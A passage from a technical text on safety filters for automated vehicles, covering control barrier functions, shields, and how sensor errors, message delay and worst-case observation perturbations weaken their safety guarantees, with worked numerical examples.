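The filter does not work with every h. If the rule is only that the gap must stay above 5 metres, then h = gap − 5, and its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds. The car's acceleration does not appear in that rate, so the condition places no limit on it. Molnar and colleagues solve this by applying the condition twice. They define a second function, dh/dt + γh, and limit how fast it falls. The rate of change of this second function contains the car's acceleration and also that of the car ahead, which on-board range sensors can hardly measure but V2V messages can supply. In the example, with both decay rates at 1 per second, the car may accelerate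 at up to 17.5 m/s² plus the acceleration of the car ahead. No car can accelerate that hard, so the filter does not intervene at this point and the braking comes later.

The barrier condition can also be used in training without a filter. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) penalise each vehicle in proportion to how far its action violates the condition. At a simulated intersection, this gave better overall performance than penalties based on distance or on time to collision. Without a filter, nothing blocks an unsafe action, so the proof of forward invariance does not apply.

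### Limited brakes and recursive feasibility

The definition of a barrier function that Molnar and colleagues use allows the car any acceleration, but real brakes have a limit, here taken as 8 m/s². Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s and comes up behind a lorry at 12 m/s with a gap of 50 metres. Then h = 50 − 45 − 5 = 0, which still counts as safe, but the condition requires braking at 12 m/s², which the car cannot do. The car can still avoid a crash, since braking at 8 m/s² brings it down to the lorry's speed after the gap has shrunk by about 20 metres, but it leaves the safe set and the guarantee no longer holds.

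A filter is recursively feasible if finding a safe action now guarantees that it will find one at every later step. Xu and colleagues explain why the usual condition does not ensure this. That condition considers only the next moment and lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction per step regardless of speed, whereas stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, with a filter that acts every 0.1 seconds and lets the gap shrink by at most 10% per step. The car covers 2 metres per step, so the filter does not intervene until the gap is below 20 metres. At 19.9 metres it applies gentle braking at 1 m/s². One step later the gap is 17.9 metres, and the filter would have to brake at about 20 m/s², which is beyond the car's full braking of 8 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s at full braking takes 25 metres, so the crash was already unavoidable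 when the filter first intervened. With full braking from this point, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 10 m/s.

Xu and colleagues point to two published CAV methods, a merging controller and a shield for several learning vehicles, whose guarantees assume that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. When it has none, the shield makes an emergency stop that is not guaranteed to be safe.

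One remedy, which Ames and colleagues use for lane keeping, is to build the limit into h. A car of typical width can move about 0.9 metres from the centre of a US lane before it crosses the line. If it drifts outwards at speed w and can accelerate sideways at no more than A, it needs w²/(2A) metres to stop drifting, so Ames and colleagues subtract that distance from the remaining room. With a drift of 0.5 m/s and A = 1 m/s², the car must start correcting by the time it is 0.775 metres from the centre. An allowed correction exists from every state in the reduced safe set. They derive similar functions for car following from the braking distance.

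Such formulas are hard to find for more complicated traffic. According to Xu and colleagues, no general method produces a valid barrier function for vehicles with limited controls. An alternative is to keep a complete emergency plan in reserve. Krasowski and colleagues describe filters that accept an action only if a sequence of further actions leads to a set of states where the car can stay safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no new sequence at the next step, the car carries out the old one. Xu and colleagues' backup-horizon barrier function applies this idea to many vehicles at once, and its plan is for all of them to come to a full stop.

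### Two vehicles with separate filters

In car following with the barrier h = gap − 1.5·v − 5, only the rear car's acceleration affects how fast h changes, so the rear car alone is responsible for avoiding a collision. In other situations, both cars are responsible.

Suppose two cars approach each other on a street where parked cars leave room for only one. Each drives at 5 m/s and they are 23 metres apart. With h = distance − 1.5·(v₁ + v₂) − 5, h is 3, and with γ = 1 the condition becomes

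a₁ + a₂ ≤ −4.67

This condition limits the sum of the two accelerations, but each car computes only its own. If each leaves the braking to the other, neither brakes. If each assumes the other will do nothing, both brake at 4.67 m/s², and their combined braking is twice what the condition requires.

The solution is for the vehicles to agree on shares of the required braking that add up to one. With equal shares, each car brakes at 2.33 m/s² or more, and the two limits together imply the joint condition. The shares can also depend on braking ability. If one vehicle is a lorry that can brake only half as hard as the car, it could take a third of the total, 1.56 m/s², and leave 3.11 m/s² to the car.

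This addition is exact in continuous time, because the rate of change of h is a sum with one term for each vehicle. Xu and colleagues point out that it fails over a finite time step. The distance between two rectangles that move and turn at the same time depends on both motions together, so the combined change can be worse than the sum of the separate changes. Each filter could then satisfy its half of the condition while the pair violates the full condition.

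The paper's own method fixes a direction between the two vehicles in advance and measures each vehicle's movement along it. Each vehicle may use only its share of the spare distance, so the vehicles keep the required clearance however each moves within its share.

They assign a larger share to the vehicle that is approaching the other. If f₁ is how far vehicle 2 lies ahead of vehicle 1, f₂ is how far vehicle 1 lies ahead of vehicle 2 (each counted as zero if the other is behind), and c is a small constant, the share of vehicle 1 is

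(f₁ + c) / (f₁ + f₂ + 2c)

For a car 20 metres behind another, with c = 1 metre, the share is 21/22, or about 95%. Equal shares would give half of the spare distance to a car that is driving away and doesn't need it.

Neither vehicle needs to know the other's next action, but both have to calculate the same spare distance. They calculate it from the positions, speeds and routes that all vehicles broadcast at every step, so the split is valid only if both use the same data.

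### What the proofs presuppose

All these guarantees are conditional, and the conditions are largely the same for shields and barrier functions:

- The state is exact. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, assume a fully observable state. The limit of −1.33 m/s² comes directly from the gap and the two speeds, and with a wrong gap the same formula gives a wrong limit.
- The model of the vehicle is correct, or at least errs on the side of caution. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers every movement the real system can make, including disturbances. Xu and colleagues guarantee safety only for their simplified model of a car, and only at the instants when the filter acts.
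- The behaviour of others has known limits. Ames and colleagues bound how hard the car ahead can brake, and Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle cooperates. Where no such limit is realistic, researchers often weaken the claim to what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, under which an unavoidable collision that another driver causes does not count as a violation.
- An allowed action exists at every step. This requires recursive feasibility and a start from which a collision is still avoidable. Xu and colleagues extend the requirement to every vehicle that appears later, so a car that enters the road too close to another can end the guarantee even if every filter works as designed.

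## What the proofs lose when the state is wrong

Of these conditions, the assumption of an exact state fails most often in traffic, because every sensor has some error and every message is slightly old. When it fails, the safety proof no longer applies. The car may still stop well short of the car ahead, but in a tighter spot the same error can cause a crash. The outcome depends largely on how much safety margin the method leaves, and the best constrained policies and the most permissive shields leave none.

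### A budget with nothing left over

A constrained policy π meets its cost budget if it acts on the true state s, but on the road it acts on an observation. Liu and colleagues write the observation as ν(s), which replaces each true state with another at most a distance ε away. The car then draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the traffic still evolves from s. This amounts to a different policy, whose cost was not checked during training.

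Liu and colleagues start from "tempting" policies to find out how much room the best policy has for such a change. These policies earn more reward than the best policy that stays within the budget. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, because no policy within it earns more than the best one. In the merging example, the bold style is tempting.

Tempting policies are the reason why the best permitted policy uses its whole budget. If it cost less, the car could toss a weighted coin before each trip and drive that trip by a tempting policy with probability

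α = (κ − C_best) / (C_tempting − C_best)

This would bring the average cost to exactly κ and raise the reward, so the supposed best policy would not be the best. In the merging example, α for the cautious style is one trip in 19. The coin enlarges the class of policies in the theorem. Liu and colleagues add that most problems do not need the coin, because ordinary policies already cover every cost between that of a cautious policy and that of a bold one.

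Any error that adds even a little cost therefore puts the best policy over budget. But some errors reduce cost. For example, if gaps appear shorter than they are, the car merges more cautiously.

If state errors raise the reward above that of the best permitted policy, the policy and the errors together form a tempting policy, which exceeds the budget, as all tempting policies do. Suppose overstated gaps turn one more trip in 19 into a bold one. The average reward then rises from 45.3 to 45.5 points and the average cost from 0.010 to 0.015. An operator who tracks only the reward would see an improvement. In Liu and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, errors chosen to raise the reward often added more cost than errors chosen to raise the cost directly.

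The argument applies to the best policy, but a trained policy may fall short of the best and keep some slack. The errors must also be large enough to raise the reward, and the policy combined with the errors must belong to the class of policies in which the original was the best. This is certain if the class contains every rule from states to action probabilities, but not if it contains only the policies that one neural network can represent. The theorems explain why a well-optimised policy is likely to be fragile, but they do not establish whether a particular one is.

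Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a given policy, a fault that misreports the same situation in the same way every time can do at least as much damage as any random error of the same size. This is because choosing the worst observation in each state is itself a Markov decision process, in which the action is the state to report, and such a process has an optimal deterministic rule.

### How the cost bound grows with the error

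Liu and colleagues give two upper bounds on how far the errors can push a policy over budget. Both depend on the policy's sensitivity L, which limits how much its action probabilities change when the observation changes. This change is measured by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If the state is in metres and L is 1, an observation that is 5 centimetres off shifts at most 5% of the probability to other actions. For a policy that draws its acceleration from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², a 5% shift corresponds to moving the centre by about 0.13 m/s².

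If the error affects only one step, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε · (p·C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here C is the largest single-step cost, and p is the largest probability, over all available actions, of entering an unsafe state next. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and p = 0.1, the first factor is 0.1 and the bracket is 0.1 + 99, so the bound is about 9.9.

Nearly all of this comes from the 99, the discounted cost of a violation at every later step. The proof allows for one wrong action leading to a violation at every step from then on. If a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, the same reasoning gives an increase of at most 0.1, which is still ten times a budget of 0.01.

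Liu and colleagues interpret p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but at γ = 0.99 it barely affects the bound, which falls from 9.91 to 9.90 when p drops from 0.1 to zero.

For errors throughout a trip, the total cost is at most

κ + 2LεC · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where p is now the largest such probability over all states. The same numbers give 0.1 × 2,080 × 99.1, or about 20,600 above the budget. The discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Part of the reason is that Liu and colleagues derive it from the inequality behind CPO, which is already too loose at this discount factor without any error in the state. To bring the excess below 1, the error would have to stay below about 0.05 millimetres.

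The formula is more useful as a guide to how harm can grow with the state error. For very small errors, the bound on the excess grows in proportion to the error. Once Lε passes about 0.0025, the squared term dominates, so going from 5 to 10 centimetres nearly quadruples the bound. A shorter horizon, with γ = 0.9, lowers the bound a great deal, to about 25, but that still exceeds the largest possible total of 10.

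A smoother policy also lowers the bound, and with L = 0 the errors add nothing. But a policy with L = 0 ignores the traffic, so it is unlikely to avoid collisions. The bounds do not apply to a policy that gives a single fixed command for each observation if that command varies smoothly with the observation. Any change of command, however slight, then counts as a total variation distance of 1, so no finite L exists. Trained policies are often run with a single fixed command for each observation. Xu and colleagues, for example, switch off the random variation when they deploy theirs.

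### A gap read three metres too long

For barrier functions, the effect of an error is easier to calculate. In the car-following example, with speeds of 15 and 12 m/s, a gap of 28.5 metres and a decay rate of 1 per second, the barrier h = gap − 1.5·v − 5 is 1 and the filter limits the acceleration to −1.33 m/s². Now suppose the sensors report a gap of 31.5 metres. The filter calculates h = 4, and its condition becomes

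−3 − 1.5a ≥ −4

which allows up to +0.67 m/s². If the policy commands +1 m/s², the car speeds up at 0.67 m/s² when it should be braking.

The true h then falls at 3 + 1.5 × 0.67 = 4 metres per second, although the barrier condition permits only 1. The car leaves the safe set after about 0.3 seconds, and the proof of forward invariance then no longer applies.

The filter still limits the damage. If the error stays constant, the filter's calculated h never drops below zero, so the true h, which is 3 metres lower, never drops below −3. This leaves at least 2 metres of the 5-metre buffer, plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Behind a car that keeps driving at 12 m/s, the following car settles at 20 metres instead of 23. In a queue that comes to a halt, it stops 2 metres from the next bumper instead of 5. The proof has failed, but the cars do not collide, though in the queue they would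 if the error exceeded 5 metres.

The same lower bound of −3 holds if the error varies, as long as it never exceeds 3 metres and the brakes can deliver the braking the filter commands. If the reading suddenly becomes correct while the car follows at 20 metres, the filter calculates h = −3 and brakes at 2 m/s². An intermittent error would make the car brake repeatedly for no visible reason.

An error in speed has a different effect. If the data show the car ahead driving at 14 m/s when its true speed is 12 m/s, the filter permits the car behind to hold its speed, and the true h falls at 3 metres per second. It can drop to minus the speed error divided by the decay rate, which is −2 here and would be −4 with a decay rate of 0.5. A low decay rate makes a car with exact data brake earlier, but it also lets an error in speed push h further below zero.

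The direction of the error also matters. If the measured gap is 3 metres too short, the filter requires braking at 3.33 m/s² instead of 1.33 m/s². The barrier condition still holds for the true state, but the car brakes harder than necessary, which the driver behind may not expect.

All this depends on the buffer in h. A shield that interferes as little as possible has no buffer, because it waits until the last moment the car can still avoid the violation. The car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, so such a shield intervenes at a gap of 25 metres. If the measured gap is 3 metres too long, the shield intervenes when the true gap is 22 metres, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 7 m/s. The error is the same as in the car-following example, but here no buffer absorbs it. A designer can add one by requiring the condition to hold for every true state consistent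 with the reading, as Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues do with their barrier functions.

### Old information

Delay produces a state error that grows with the length of the delay and with how sharply the other vehicle manoeuvres. Suppose a car drives 23 metres behind another, both at 12 m/s, and knows about the car ahead only from the messages that car sends. The messages stop just as the car ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², and the follower's software assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. After one second, the car ahead has covered 9 metres instead of the predicted 12 and has slowed to 6 m/s, so the predicted position is wrong by 3 metres and the predicted speed by 6 m/s.

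With the assumed data, h stays at zero and the filter lets the following car hold its speed. The table gives the situation when the next message arrives, for three lengths of silence:

| Silence | Error in position | Error in speed | Actual gap | Braking the filter then demands | Result of full braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 m | 6 m/s | 20 m | 6 m/s² | stops 14 m short |
| 2 s | 12 m | 12 m/s | 11 m | 16 m/s² | stops 2 m short |
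| 2.5 s | 18 m | 12 m/s | 5 m | 20 m/s² | hits the car ahead at 8 m/s |

After one second without a message, the car has left the safe set, but the filter still has a solution. After two seconds, no command that the brakes can deliver satisfies the condition, and the car avoids a collision only if some other rule makes it brake fully. A collision becomes unavoidable after about 2.2 seconds. But the vehicles usually broadcast ten times a second, and at that interval the same manoeuvre leads to errors of only 3 centimetres and 0.6 m/s. A working radar would also normally detect the braking well before 2.2 seconds.

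Delay is also a problem for shields computed as a game. On the toy road of cells, suppose the rear car is moving at speed 4 and the last known gap, now one step old, is 14 cells. The current gap is 10 or 11, depending on whether the car ahead has moved. A shield that treats 14 as the current gap lets the rear car hold its speed. If the car ahead is standing still, the gap then shrinks from 10 to 6, which is outside the winning region. A shield that accounts for the delay can permit only actions that are safe at both 10 and 11 cells. That leaves only braking, which is unnecessary when the gap is 11.

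In that example delay reduces speed somewhat, but it can also make a guarantee impossible. Suppose a car is too close to a deer to stop, and the deer steps to the left or to the right. With current information the car can pass on the other side. If the information is one step old, the deer may be on either side, and neither swerve is safe in both cases.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) calculates which states a shield can still protect for a given worst-case delay. With a delay of δ steps, the shield in effect has to choose each action δ steps ahead, so it must track the δ actions already chosen but not yet reflected in its data. In the worst case the computation grows exponentially with δ. The algorithm saves computation by increasing the delay one step at a time, because a state that no shield can protect at one delay cannot be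 protected at any longer delay.

A state's controllability, the largest delay at which a shield can still protect it, is not the same as its distance from danger. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) constructs a game in which a state is a fixed number of steps from a violation yet tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. On the toy road, a gap of 7 cells at speed 4 has this property. It lies on the edge of the winning region, but constant braking is safe whatever the car ahead does, so the shield needs no further information.

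Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested such shields in CARLA on a deliberately reckless driving program that approached an intersection at the same time as another car. The game had about 1.1 million states and time steps of half a second. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and intervened for longer, and it avoided a collision in every situation they tried. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three.

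In a second scenario, where pedestrians could move 1 metre per time step in any direction, the car occasionally reached states in which the shield permitted no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. No violation followed, but the guarantee did not hold at those moments. Even a proof that accounts for delay depends on how well the game's grid represents real motion.

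### Two vehicles with different data

When several vehicles filter their own actions, each can also have a different version of the state. For example, two cars might approach a merge almost side by side, under the rule that the car behind makes room. If both have position errors of a couple of metres, each car's data can show that it is ahead. Each shield, working correctly on its own data, then permits its car to continue because the other should give way, and neither car brakes.

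The guarantees for separate filters assume that this case does not arise. *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles (2020)* cites a proof that agents of equal ability avoid collisions if each takes half the responsibility and every agent's optimisation problem has a solution. The two halves add up to the full responsibility only if both agents start from the same joint condition. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance (2026)*, which deals with drones, describes equal sharing as a common assumption.

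Fixed shares tolerate errors in distance fairly well. On the narrow street, two cars that share the braking equally must each brake at 2.33 m/s². If the second car's data overstate the distance by 6 metres, it brakes at only 0.33 m/s². The true h then falls at 6 metres per second instead of the permitted 3. It can drop to −3, half of the second car's error, because with equal shares the lower bound on h depends on the average of the two errors.

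Cars can still collide if each one takes full responsibility for avoiding a collision and expects nothing of the others. This is true even with exact data, because when there is room to spare, each car may use all of it. If two cars are 35 metres apart, the joint condition lets their accelerations add up to at most 3.33 m/s². Under the rule of full responsibility, each car may accelerate at 3.33 m/s², so together they can reach twice the limit. On the narrow street they make up for this later by braking twice as hard as necessary. Where paths cross, they may fail to make up for it, and *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers (2020)* gives an example in which two agents collide although both follow this rule.

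That paper also considers a remedy for agents that share responsibility equally but whose optimisation problem may have no solution. Each agent solves the others' problems as well as its own and brakes if any of these problems has no solution. This again relies on common data, since an agent with a different state solves a different problem from its neighbour's.

Shares that depend on the cars' positions are more sensitive to position errors than fixed shares. In Xu and colleagues' method, the two shares of the spare distance are guaranteed to add up to one only if both cars calculate them from the same positions. Suppose two cars drive exactly side by side, and each has data that place the other 3 metres too far forward. With the constant of 4.6 metres that Xu and colleagues use in their simulations, each car calculates a share of 7.6/12.2, or 62%. Together they may use 125% of the spare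 distance, which is 2.5 metres if that distance is 2 metres. The required clearance may be as little as 10 centimetres, so the extra half metre can make the cars collide.

To save computation, each vehicle in this method applies the condition only to neighbours it could reach before both have stopped. The formula is symmetric, so two vehicles with the same data either both apply the condition or both skip it. If an old message makes one vehicle wrongly place the other out of range, it ignores the other, and only the other vehicle restricts its movement.

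However, two cars can agree on a position that is wrong. If a car broadcasts a wrong position and uses the same wrong position in its own filter, both cars work from the same numbers and their shares add up to one. But the distance they divide between them is wrong, so they can collide even if each keeps to its share.

### No best policy under wrong observations

If state errors are unavoidable, researchers could include them in the decision problem and look for the policy that performs best under the worst errors. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that one may not exist under worst-case state errors.

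The state-adversarial Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary kind. For every state s, a set B(s) lists the states that the observation may report in place of s, and an adversary chooses from this list to minimise the reward. The adversary changes only the observation, not the true state, and can represent worst-case sensor noise as well as a human attacker. In ordinary partial observability each observation has a fixed probability, whereas here the worst error depends on the policy.

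For a fixed policy, the value under the worst errors is no harder to define than in the ordinary case, and a recursion that calculates it state by state always converges. The difficulty arises in finding the best policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions, A₁ and A₂. Each step earns 1 point if the policy takes A₂ in S₁ or A₁ in either of the other states. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the rewarded action earns a discounted total of 100 points from any starting state.

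Now let the adversary report any of the three states at any time. It can show the policy S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The policy that was perfect then takes the wrong action at every step and earns 0. Other policies do better, but none does best everywhere:

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for exact observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
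| Either action with probability 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A₁ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A₂ | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

To earn 100 from S₂, a policy must take A₁ there with certainty. Because the adversary can report any state, the policy must then take A₁ after every observation, so it earns nothing from S₁. No policy can therefore match the best entry in every column. A car faces a similar conflict if it cannot tell whether the nearest danger is in front or behind, because braking is right only if the danger is in front.

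The example also shows that randomness can help, whereas in ordinary Markov decision processes a deterministic policy is always good enough. No deterministic policy in the example earns at least 50 from every state. The coin-tossing policy does, because its action does not depend on the observation, so the adversary cannot exploit it.

The adversary in the example is unusually powerful, since it can report any state in place of any other. An adversary limited to position errors of half a metre could do much less. The theorem shows that a best policy does not always exist, but one may still exist for a particular traffic problem with small errors. The theorem also concerns policies that act on the current observation alone. Most cars combine successive readings, which would make a sudden jump in a neighbour's reported position easier to detect.

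Zhang, Chen and colleagues also bound how much value a policy can lose to the worst errors. The loss is at most the total variation distance between the policy's actions with and without the error, multiplied by a constant that is about 19,800 for γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step. With a distance of 0.05, the bound is 990, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is derived with tools from the CPO paper and has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' cost bound. It suggested a training penalty that discourages policies from changing their actions much when the observation changes a little. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary (2021)*, alternates between training an adversary against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary.

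In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) study several learning agents, each with its own adversary. If the true state is s₁, one agent may receive s₂ and another s₃, just as two cars may have different data. All agents share one reward. Han and colleagues prove that there is not always a joint policy that is best from every state under the worst errors.

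It has also been proved that a Nash equilibrium, a weaker goal at which no agent gains by changing its policy alone, may not exist when agents do not know the true state. The agents and their adversaries have an equilibrium for each state, but the equilibria for different states can call for different behaviour after the same observation. An agent that does not know which state it is in cannot follow both.

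Errors in the state are harmless in theory if the adversary follows a fixed rule that turns every true state into a distinct wrong one. The agents can then learn to act on the wrong states, so the problem becomes an ordinary game between several agents. One example is a radar that always places cars half a metre too far left, provided the same radar was used in training. The result no longer applies if the radar's alignment changes after training.

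Han and colleagues propose a goal that is always attainable if states and actions are finite. Their robust agent policy maximises the value under the worst errors, averaged over the states in which a trip may start. Averaging resolves the conflict between states by weighting them, so a policy can score well overall and still do badly from states where trips rarely start. Suppose trips in the three-state example start in S₁ one time in ten and otherwise in S₂ or S₃. Always choosing A₁ then scores 90 and the coin-tossing policy scores 50, although always choosing A₁ earns nothing from S₁. If S₁ stood for a rare and dangerous traffic situation, training would accept poor performance there, much as a cost budget allows a few very bad trips.

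These non-existence results concern reward and do not rule out safety. A car standing still in a safe place can ignore every observation and remain safe. A policy that makes progress and keeps its distance under every permitted error may also exist, even if no single policy is best from every state. Proving that such a policy exists requires a limit on how wrong the state can be.

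## Proofs that allow a bounded error in the state

These proofs usually limit the state error to a bound ε, the largest error that the method must withstand. A robust method treats the observation as the centre of a set of possible states and looks for an action that is safe in all of them. The proof then holds without the exact state, as long as the true state lies in the set.

### A barrier condition for every possible state

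The car-following filter limits how fast h = gap − 1.5·v − 5 may fall. Its robust version requires

min [dh/dt + γh] ≥ 0

where the minimum runs over every state within ε of the observation. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, prove that a car that satisfies this condition stays in the safe set. The true state is one of the candidates, so if the smallest value is not negative, neither is the value at the true state, and the earlier proof of forward invariance applies.

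Suppose that only the gap is uncertain. The worst candidate is then the shortest possible gap, so the filter subtracts ε from the reading. With speeds of 15 and 12 m/s and a decay rate of 1 per second, the limit on the acceleration becomes

a ≤ (reading − ε − 30.5) / 1.5

The true gap in the running example is 28.5 metres, and with exact data the car has to brake at 1.33 m/s². The table gives the acceleration limit in m/s² for different readings and error bounds:

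| Reading | No allowance | 3 m bound | 5 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 m (5 m too long) | +2.00 | 0.00 | −1.33 |
| 31.5 m (3 m too long) | +0.67 | −1.33 | −2.67 |
| 28.5 m (exact) | −1.33 | −3.33 | −4.67 |
| 25.5 m (3 m too short) | −3.33 | −5.33 | −6.67 |
| 23.5 m (5 m too short) | −4.67 | −6.67 | −8.00 |

With a 3-metre error bound, the filter still commands the −1.33 m/s² that the true state requires when the measured gap is 3 metres too long. When the measurement is exact, it commands −3.33 m/s². The car then brakes 2 m/s² harder than necessary because the same measurement could come from a gap 3 metres shorter. Behind a car travelling at a steady 12 m/s, it settles at a gap of 26 metres instead of 23. If every car in a lane kept the longer gap and each were 4.5 metres long, the lane would carry about 1,420 cars an hour instead of 1,570.

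In the top row, the error is 5 metres but the filter allows for only 3, so the proof no longer applies, and the car holds its speed when it should be braking. As long as the brakes can deliver what the filter commands, the true h can still drop only to −2, because only 2 metres of the error lie beyond the bound.

Allowing for errors in speed makes the filter more cautious. Ahmad and colleagues use the same error bound ε for positions in metres and speeds in metres per second, and apply it to the car's own state as well as its neighbour's. With ε = 1, the running example's condition tightens by 5.5: 2 for the two speeds in dh/dt, 2 for the two positions in h, and 1.5 for the car's own speed in h. The filter then commands an acceleration of −5 m/s², even when the readings are exact. If a car knows its own state exactly, as Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues assume, the condition tightens by only 2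 and the filter commands −2.67 m/s².

The allowance also helps cars that filter their actions separately. In the narrow-street example, two cars with equal shares of the braking could exceed the joint limit because their data differed. If each car calculates its half from the shortest distance consistent with its data, neither takes more than half of what the true distance permits, so the joint condition holds. This also works for shares that depend on position, if each car takes the smallest share consistent with its data.

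### Where the bound comes from

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) defines a barrier condition of this kind for machines that estimate their state with a learned perception system. It also uses the condition in reverse, to calculate how much error the perception system may have. In the running example, suppose the car can brake at no more than 5.886 m/s², the limit in Ahmad and colleagues' simulations. The filter can then always find a command if the error bound is at most about 3.4 metres. At that bound, the worst reading is 3.4 metres too short and the filter subtracts another 3.4 metres as an allowance, so it commands an acceleration of about −5.9 m/s².

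*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known bound on the error in each component of the state, though the bound may vary with the state and over time. A designer can derive it from the properties of the estimator or with verification tools.

A limit on the error that varies over time can cover delay. If the car ahead can brake at up to 6 m/s², a message that is half a second old may be wrong by up to 0.75 metres in position and 3 m/s in speed. If a prediction from that message gives the running example's gap and speeds, the robust filter commands an acceleration of −3.83 m/s². After a second without a message, the errors can reach 3 metres and 6 m/s, and the filter commands −7.33 m/s². A car that relies on radio alone would therefore brake hard after every short outage, whether or not the car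 ahead had braked.

Some errors have no useful bound. Normally distributed noise, for example, has no maximum. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, about one reading in 740 overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres, or one every 74 seconds at ten independent readings a second. A single bad reading lasts a tenth of a second and does little harm, but a persistent error would be harmful. A bound on position errors also does not protect against a vehicle missing from the data, because the filter has no condition for that vehicle.

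*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method whose guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. The filter treats the estimate as exact but adds an adjustable term that makes the barrier condition stricter. If the errors are small, the car stays in the original safe set. Beyond a threshold, the method guarantees only that the car stays in a larger set, much as a 3-metre error without any allowance kept the true h above −3. A stronger extra term tolerates larger errors, but if it is too strong, slight changes in the reading make the command fluctuate drastically.

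### When the brakes cannot deliver

In the bottom-right cell of the table, the filter requires an acceleration of −8 m/s². The true gap is 28.5 metres, but the reading is 5 metres too short and the filter subtracts another 5 metres to allow for error, so it uses a gap of 18.5 metres. The car can brake at no more than 5.886 m/s², so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The true state requires only −1.33 m/s², and full braking would be more than enough. But the proof covers only commands that satisfy the filter's condition, and the car cannot carry out any of them.

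Ahmad and colleagues prove that any command satisfying the robust condition keeps the cars safe, but they do not prove that such a command always exists within the brake limits. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues penalize the learning policy whenever its choice leaves the controller without a solution, which discourages such situations but does not exclude them.

A filter that acts at intervals also needs each command to remain safe until the next one. Ahmad and colleagues calculate an acceleration that is safe for every state in a box around the current reading, and recalculate only when a reading approaches the edge of the box or a neighbour's trust score (explained below) changes enough. The old and new readings can each be wrong by ε, so the program has to recalculate 2ε before the edge. With a 3 m bound, the box must extend more than 6 m in each direction, and the command must be safe for the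 worst state inside it. The method saves messages and computation but makes the car more cautious.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with limited control and state error together. Its method keeps an emergency plan in reserve, predicts the vehicle's path under that plan from the estimated state, and bounds how far the true path can deviate from the prediction. The predicted path must stay clear of danger by a margin that covers this deviation. The paper proves that a safe command within the vehicle's limits exists as long as the estimate lies in the smaller set of states that this margin allows.

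Suppose a car approaching a stopped vehicle plans to brake fully at 8 m/s². It measures its speed as 20 m/s, with possible errors of 1 m/s in speed and 3 metres in the gap. In the worst case, it is travelling at 21 m/s and needs 27.6 metres to stop, and the gap is 3 metres shorter than measured. The plan is therefore safe if the measured gap is at least 30.6 metres. If the car brakes at that distance and its measurements are exact, it stops 5.6 metres short of the vehicle. In the same situation, the shield without a buffer ignored a 3-metre error and let the car hit the stopped vehicle at about 7 m/s.

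This plan is safe for every state consistent with the first reading, so the car can carry it out to the end even if later readings are more alarming. The guarantee fails if an error exceeds its bound or if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, for example on ice.

### Training against the worst allowed error

A constrained policy has no filter that could add a margin at each step, so the margin has to come from training. Liu and colleagues replace the ordinary constrained problem with this one:

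maximise J_R(π∘ν) subject to J_C(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every allowed ν

As before, an allowed ν is a rule that reports a state at most ε away from the true one, and π∘ν is the policy π acting on the reported states.

The constraint covers infinitely many error rules, but for a given policy it is enough to check the maximum-cost attack, which is the allowed rule that leads to the highest expected cost. A policy that stays within its budget under this attack stays within it under every allowed error.

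Liu and colleagues' training method collects trips during which an attack falsifies the observations, then updates the policy and its Lagrange multiplier as usual. It also updates the attack, because the worst error depends on the policy. The error bound starts small and grows during training, because a strong attack at the beginning could prevent the policy from exploring. They warn that the method can require a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex problems.

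Finding the worst error is harder than defining it. The program starts at the true state and moves the reported state in small steps in the direction that most increases the predicted cost of the policy's action. If a step goes beyond the error bound, the program moves the report back to the edge. A critic network supplies the predicted cost. The search takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it can miss the worst error for several reasons:

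- It follows the slope from its starting point. Suppose a merging policy reacts to no error below 1.5 metres, but an error of 2 metres makes it go instead of yield. Near the true state the slope is zero, so with a 3 m bound the search can stop at once and never reach the dangerous report.
- The critic is itself a trained network, and its estimates can be wrong, particularly for situations that are rare in the training trips.
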